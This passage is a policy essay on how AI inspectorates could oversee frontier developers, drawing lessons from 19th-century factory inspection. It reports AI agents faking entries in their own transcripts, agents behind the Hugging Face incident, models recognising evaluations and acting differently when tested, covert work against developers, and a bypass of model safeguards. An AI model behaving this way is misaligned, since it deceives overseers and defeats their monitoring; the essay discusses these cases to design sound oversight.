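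METR wrote the report, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the redactions METR noted in the text.

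METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Like any investigator who needs an invitation, it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this worry had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by its conclusions.

### Protecting trade secrets

METR works with several rival developers, and each needs to know that its secrets will not reach the others. In a February 2026 description of its practices, METR says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which company they mean. Only the people evaluating a model can see its answers.

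New METR staff practise handling awkward questions, and the organisation keeps a log of slips and near-misses. METR warns them about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, and tells them not to confirm that it lacks access to a particular model, because this helps a listener work out which models it can access.

METR must also keep its voluntary work apart from its work for regulators. It earns a small part of its income from advising the EU's AI Office, which can fine the companies that give METR access. A developer might share less if it feared that its answers would reach the regulator.

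An auditor that holds secrets becomes a target for attackers. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An inspectorate could leave the most secret material on the developer's machines, as METR's team at Anthropic can, but the company may then be able to see which files inspectors open on its laptops.

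These precautions make it reasonable to let inspectors read secret material, but someone still has to decide how much the public sees. An inspectorate could give its full report to a public body and let an independent person rather than the developer rule on disputed redactions.

### Standard records and unannounced checks

AI inspectors could require a few short records in a set form, like the mills' registers:

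- every model in use inside the company, with the dates of use
- every safety test, including those the company abandoned or the model failed
- every serious incident, with the time it began and the time staff noticed it
- every period when monitoring was switched off

The incident record would help inspectors see which company has the most trouble. METR's public report cannot show this because its 44 incidents came from a mix of company publications, private disclosures and METR's own tests. The times in the record would also reveal slow detection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face incident to discover that its own models were responsible.

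Mill owners could falsify their registers, and AI agents can tamper with records of what they did. METR estimated that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed at OpenAI contained entries the agents had faked, though the fakes it found were small and easy to spot. The logs should therefore be stored where neither the agents nor the team under inspection can change them.

News of Horner's arrival travelled ahead of him, but an AI inspector who already has a desk in the building could ask without warning for a random sample of the previous week's transcripts. If one transcript in every 1,000 contains serious misbehaviour, the chance that 3,000 transcripts drawn at random include none is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. An inspector who finds nothing in such a sample can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, as long as whoever reads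 the transcripts would recognise misbehaviour. The inspector needs to draw the sample, because one chosen by the company would not support that conclusion, however large it was.

### Tips from staff

Horner found the hidden children at Earby only after an anonymous letter told him where to look. An AI company's staff could similarly tell an inspector which test to ask about or which log is missing.

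California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

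This protection is useful but has gaps. An engineer outside the safety staff who noticed that somebody had disabled a monitor might not qualify for it. SB 53 does not protect reports made to private auditors, although Illinois relies on such auditors for its audits. A lawsuit can also take years, and an employee in such a small industry may fear, as mill workers did, that no other employer will hire a known informer.

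Companies can also use money to keep people quiet. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it in May 2024.

Anonymity may protect staff better than a right to sue, but it is hard to keep when only ten people know about a training run and the company's computers record who opened each file. Inspectors can help protect it by hiding the purpose of a search, as the sub-inspector did at Earby by making his usual examination first. An AI inspector with a tip about one team's logs could ask five teams for theirs.

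### Rewriting a vague promise

Anthropic describes the White House accord as a pledge "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". An inspector would struggle to prove that a company had broken this promise. A developer that let one evaluator test a public model for a day could claim to have kept it. A checkable version might read:

> By 1 March each year, an auditor whom the developer did not choose publishes a report covering every model the developer's staff used for more than 30 days in the previous year. Within two working days of a request, the developer gives the auditor any record that its own risk team can see. The report marks every redaction and gives the reason.

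The numbers are only examples, but each sentence makes a breach easy to see. There is a breach if the report is missing on 2 March, if it omits a model in the company's register, or if the auditor is still waiting for a record on the third day. The fixed working day of 1850 also made breaches easier for factory inspectors to see.

Precise rules are also easier to evade by staying just inside their limits. A developer could retire a model after 29 days and replace it with a nearly identical one, so the rule would need to define a new model and be revised regularly. Even a company that met every deadline could build something dangerous.

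### When a model recognises a test

A factory inspector could see that a child was in the mill, but an AI inspector has to use a model's behaviour and the company's safeguards to infer the chance that the model will do serious harm next year.

The contrast is real, but factory inspectors also had to infer a lot, because the offence usually depended on a child's age or working hours rather than on whether a child was present.

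AI inspectors face a problem that mill inspectors did not, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Parents could pad a child's stockings to deceive the surgeon measuring the child's height, but being measured did not change the height itself. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a leading model it had tested before release usually considered that it might be in an evaluation.

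Rozenshtein and Brundage use the term "Volkswagen problem" for the need for evaluations that a developer or model cannot fool. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Its engineers did this deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. If a model recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, though recognising the test does not prove that it would behave worse.

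Inspectors should therefore give more weight to records of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. They would also need to know how far to trust a model's written reasoning. METR thought that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies' most capable models could not reason at length without writing it down. METR relied on non-public information about how the companies had built the models, and on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. An inspector should be able to check such statements against training records. Readers may have to trust the inspector on this point, since Anthropic can redact information about the design of its models.

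At OpenAI, Apollo plans to assess whether training gave models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If a model recognises tests, the test results become less reliable, but Apollo would still have the training records and the logs of internal use. The four answers partly depend on one another, though, because finding no attempts in the logs would be much less reassuring if monitors could not detect such reasoning.

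Even extensive access may leave the risk uncertain. In the November assessment, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. AI inspectors should therefore report breaches of the rules separately from their judgement of the risk. They can prove from records that a company skipped a test or reported an incident late. If they presented such a breach only as part of a forecast about a dangerous model, the company could dispute the forecast and avoid answering for the breach.

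## What powers should AI inspectors have, and who should employ them?

Governments should probably employ the AI inspectors who look for the worst dangers, and leave routine compliance audits to licensed private firms that developers do not choose. Public inspectors would need most of the powers that factory inspectors had, backed by much larger fines. They would also need the power to briefly halt dangerous work before a court hears the case, which factory inspectors never had.

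### Government inspectors

Developers neither choose nor pay government inspectors, so an inspector can write a harsh report without losing next year's work. The power to enter premises, compel answers and read state secrets about weapons is also easier to justify for a public official than for a private firm.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, made an early attempt to work out when governments do their own auditing. They compared eight American cases and one European one: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each, they asked who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

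Public bodies did more of the work where risks were uncertain, outsiders could be badly harmed, compliance was expensive to check and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, officials take part in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and the government only checks the auditors.

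Frontier AI is closer to aviation in most of these respects. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in evaluations that need deep access to a model or expose sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a company's governance and security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to the model. This division is sensible, but the study describes who audits each industry and does not measure how well the audits work.

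The study also estimates that a public body in the US or EU might need hundreds of auditing staff, far more than the 25 to 40 people who could examine five developers. It scales staff numbers from other industries to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion a year. Scaling from the 1,200 people who work on medical devices gives 100 to 200 staff, while scaling from the 40 who work on nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000. The study calls these estimates rough, and revenue is a poor guide to an inspector's workload because a developer can double its sales without training more models. Still, a body that also wrote standards and supervised private auditors would need more than 40 people.

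### Private verifiers

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the newsletter fathomai, argues for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The government would set safety outcomes, and licensed expert bodies would compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers would opt in to gain a trusted label and more legal certainty.

IVOs could pay market salaries and change their methods faster than most government departments. A minister could not replace their staff, and the government could withdraw the licence of an IVO that did poor work while keeping the others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that law enforcement could struggle to handle a flood of new kinds of misconduct if governments relied only on punishing harm afterwards. It also argues against using lawsuits for damages to make developers pay for harm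 they cause others.

The weak point of letting developers hire their own verifiers is that they can look for lenient ones, as mill families could with doctors. Competition may make this worse. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones unless the market has rules. Desai, whose firm sells such audits, points out that an auditor may even have helped design the controls it is judging. The White House accord does not rule this out.

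Making the scheme voluntary is also a weakness, because a reckless developer could stay out, as careless boiler owners did. If "legal certainty" means protection from lawsuits, developers would have a good reason to opt in, but an even stronger incentive to look for a lenient verifier.

*Independent Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), raises the possibility that AI auditors could be liable for false assurance. Like the boiler insurers, they would then have money at stake when they missed a fault. But an independent verification organization (IVO) could never pay for a catastrophe, because its losses would be limited to its own assets and insurance.

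### A mixture

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign accredited private auditors to companies and pay for the work from industry fees. The Federation wants Congress to have agencies supervise these auditors rather than do the testing themselves, partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode neutral oversight by federal agencies. One of these, *Loper Bright*, ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and another, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of a regulatory commission.

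A clearinghouse that could stop sending work to an auditor would have the same power over auditors that factory inspectors had over certifying surgeons after 1844. Auditors would therefore need a right of appeal.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Government | Taxpayers or a compulsory levy | Ministers can interfere |
| IVOs in an open market | Developer | Developer | Auditors want to please the customer |
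| Federation's clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Reckless developers can stay out |
| Stein and colleagues' mixture | Government, for critical audits | Public budget and industry fees | Government must recruit many specialists |

The best arrangement would combine the last two and make both the audits and the fees compulsory. In the example of 23 inspectors for five developers, the government would employ the 16 who run evaluations, and private firms could employ the seven who check compliance.

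The government should also do more of the inspection work at first than it plans to do in the long run. Stein and colleagues find that in aviation, healthcare and several other fields, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, which let them write clearer standards and, over time, hand some of the work to private auditors. Illinois, by contrast, is trying to start with private auditors.

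### Entry, documents and interviews

Every AI inspector, including those on loan from a private firm, should have the full right of entry that factory deputies lacked until 1844. There are modern precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). The EU authorities that police AI products can enter business premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, read source code (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

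*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that governments could already carry out surprise inspections of data centres, though these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Such a visit might reveal a developer's undeclared computers but would show little about what a model was doing, so inspectors would usually learn more from access to the company's systems.

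The power to demand documents is only useful if the documents exist. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time, oversight begins too late. An inspectorate should therefore be able to order a company to keep a particular record, as factory inspectors could from 1833. The inspectorate could protect some trade secrets by having an AI system read the company's code and report only possible breaches. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests this but says it would be difficult for inspectors to confirm that the system has checked everything it should and that nobody has fooled it.

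AI inspectors need the right to question staff alone and to question people who have recently left, both of which factory inspectors gained in 1844. The law should also void any contract that stops a former employee from answering.

### Fines

Some AI penalties would deter a rich company no more than Lancashire's £1 fines deterred mill owners. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year earns California's maximum fine of $1 million in less than 20 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover equals about eleven days' revenue.

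A fine also has to be large enough to make up for the breaches that inspectors miss. If a company gains $100 million by skipping a test, and inspectors catch one such breach in four, only a fine above $400 million would make skipping it unprofitable on average. Legislators should therefore base the maximum fine on revenue. They should also let courts impose a separate fine for each model and each day, so that every further breach adds to the total.

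Someone other than the inspector should decide serious cases, as in British factory law after 1844. The European Commission both investigates and fines AI developers, so developers could complain that it judges its own cases, although they can appeal to the EU's courts.

An independent court is no help if it favours the defendant, as Florence Kelley found in Alton. A frontier developer is unlikely to have its own managers on the bench, but it may be a large local employer and taxpayer. A national court or specialist tribunal whose judges own no shares in AI companies would be safer. For late or incomplete records, the inspectorate could use Horner's idea of a small fixed fine, with a hearing only if the company asks for one.

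### Orders to delay or stop

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw its models, though it had no law designed for the purpose. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, offered to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

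The government pointed to a way around the safeguards but published no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known. It trained a filter to block the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

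The June order shows that a government can act within days, and why it needs rules for doing so. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from five jurisdictions and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when work could resume.

An order to stop should cover training and internal use as well as public release, because nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. The developer must also be able to obey the order. In Perez's study of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent. Among the incidents where a stop had been possible, those involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. These results are approximate because two language models classified the incidents, but inspectors should still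 have developers rehearse a shutdown before they need one.

### When persuasion is too slow

Factory inspectors could start with persuasion because most offences were repeated and the inspectors could come back. If an owner ignored a warning about working hours, his workers suffered for longer, but the inspector could still prosecute him next time. AI inspectors could treat a developer that files its incident reports late in much the same way, with a warning first and a prosecution if it ignores the warning.

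Persuasion works less well when a single failure may cause irreversible harm. If thieves copy a frontier model, a later fine will not recover the copy. If a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, a follow-up inspection the next month will come too late to prevent the harm.

Mills also had irreversible harms, such as accidents on high shafts that inspectors had let owners leave unfenced. The relevant distinction is therefore between breaches whose harm can be reversed and those whose harm can't, and both kinds occur in both industries. But one irreversible AI failure could harm far more people than any mill accident.

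A serious objection to this argument is that inspectors depend on what companies tell them, and a company that fears a shutdown may tell them less. NTIA warns that pressure to open up to outsiders may discourage firms from examining themselves rigorously. An engineer may not write down a worry that an inspector could later use against the company. Much of the best access so far has also come without any threat of punishment. Nolan (2026) reports one such offer of access in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

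If inspectors could order a halt, developers might disclose fewer faults, but more faults could still get fixed. Suppose, for illustration, that developers have 100 dangerous faults. Under a purely cooperative system they disclose 90, and inspectors persuade them to fix 70 per cent of those in time, which is 63. If the power to order a halt ensured that every disclosed fault was fixed in time, more would be fixed as long as developers still disclosed more than 63. Nobody knows the real numbers, but inspectors who could also read the logs themselves would lose less information if companies disclosed less.

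### A graduated scheme

The law can keep most of the benefits of cooperation if it punishes concealment much more heavily than the original mistake. The time limits in this scheme are only suggestions.

| Problem | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in a record | Advice, and two weeks to correct it | Small fixed fine for each further day |
| Late incident report or missed test | Published warning with a deadline | Court fine based on revenue |
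| Hidden or falsified evidence | Court fine, and closer inspection | Penalties for the senior managers responsible |
| Credible risk of severe, irreversible harm | Halt of up to 14 days, with a court hearing within three | Longer halt, if the court agrees |

A developer that promptly reported its own mistake would pay no fine for it. Inspectors could still order a halt, because reporting a mistake does not make the model less dangerous. They could skip the milder steps when the possible harm was irreversible.

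The halt needs the most safeguards, because the inspectorate could impose it for up to three days without a court's approval. Two senior inspectors should have to sign the order, state their evidence and say what the developer must do to end the halt. The halt would lapse unless the court extended it. Missing evidence should sometimes be enough to justify a halt, for example when a developer refuses access to a model after a serious incident. Otherwise developers could avoid a halt by hiding evidence.

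The inspectorate should also record each decision not to order a halt, with the reasons, and publish the record later. If Stuart had been required to explain every case he let go, his superiors could have seen sooner how lenient he was.

### Protection from ministers and companies

The American testing centre CAISI shows how weak a government body can become. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that a new director appointed in April lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

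Former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry.

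Secure tenure would help. The head of an inspectorate could serve a single fixed term of, say, seven years, and be removed only for misconduct or neglect, after an independent panel had published its reasons. Neglect should be a ground for removal because tenure would otherwise protect inspectors like Stuart as well as those like Horner. In the United States, *Slaughter* may make it difficult to protect federal inspectors this way, which is a good reason to keep some auditors outside the government.

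Inspectors also need the right to publish reports on fixed dates without a minister's approval. Horner could refuse to soften a report in 1856 partly because newspapers and MPs expected to read it. Governments readily keep AI oversight secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it.

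Funding needs similar protection. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That would cover half the cost of 40 evaluators at the top of METR's pay range. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit. This would stop a company from paying its own assessor directly, but companies could leave a voluntary fund after a bad report. A compulsory levy fixed for five years would be safer. If an inspectorate cost $50 million a year, five developers would pay $10 million each. Fines should go to the treasury so that inspectors never profit from a prosecution.

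Companies and the public need protection from the inspectorate too, since a government could use its access to spy on users or punish a company it disliked. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests collecting as little information as possible, limiting what officials may use it for, creating an oversight board, and making the powers expire unless legislators renew them.

### Cost, delay and false reassurance

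Ten million dollars a year is a small expense for a frontier developer, but it could ruin a start-up. Desai warns that audits small firms cannot afford would leave gaps across the market. The levy and the full examination should therefore apply only to companies that train the most capable models.

Delay is a more serious problem. A six-week evaluation that began only when a model was finished would delay every release by six weeks, so inspectors should do most of their testing during development. Mistaken halts would also hurt users. The June order took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend computer networks. A 14-day halt to all sales would cost a company with annual revenue of $30 billion about $1.2 billion. That would be worth paying to remove a 1 per cent chance of more than $120 billion in damage, but inspectors will rarely be able to estimate such a chance with any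 confidence.

The hardest objection to answer is that a weak audit may be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Desai notes that customers can also mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

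Inspectors can reduce this danger by never certifying a model as "safe". Each report should begin with what the inspectors could not examine, and a developer that quotes the report in its advertising should have to quote that part too.
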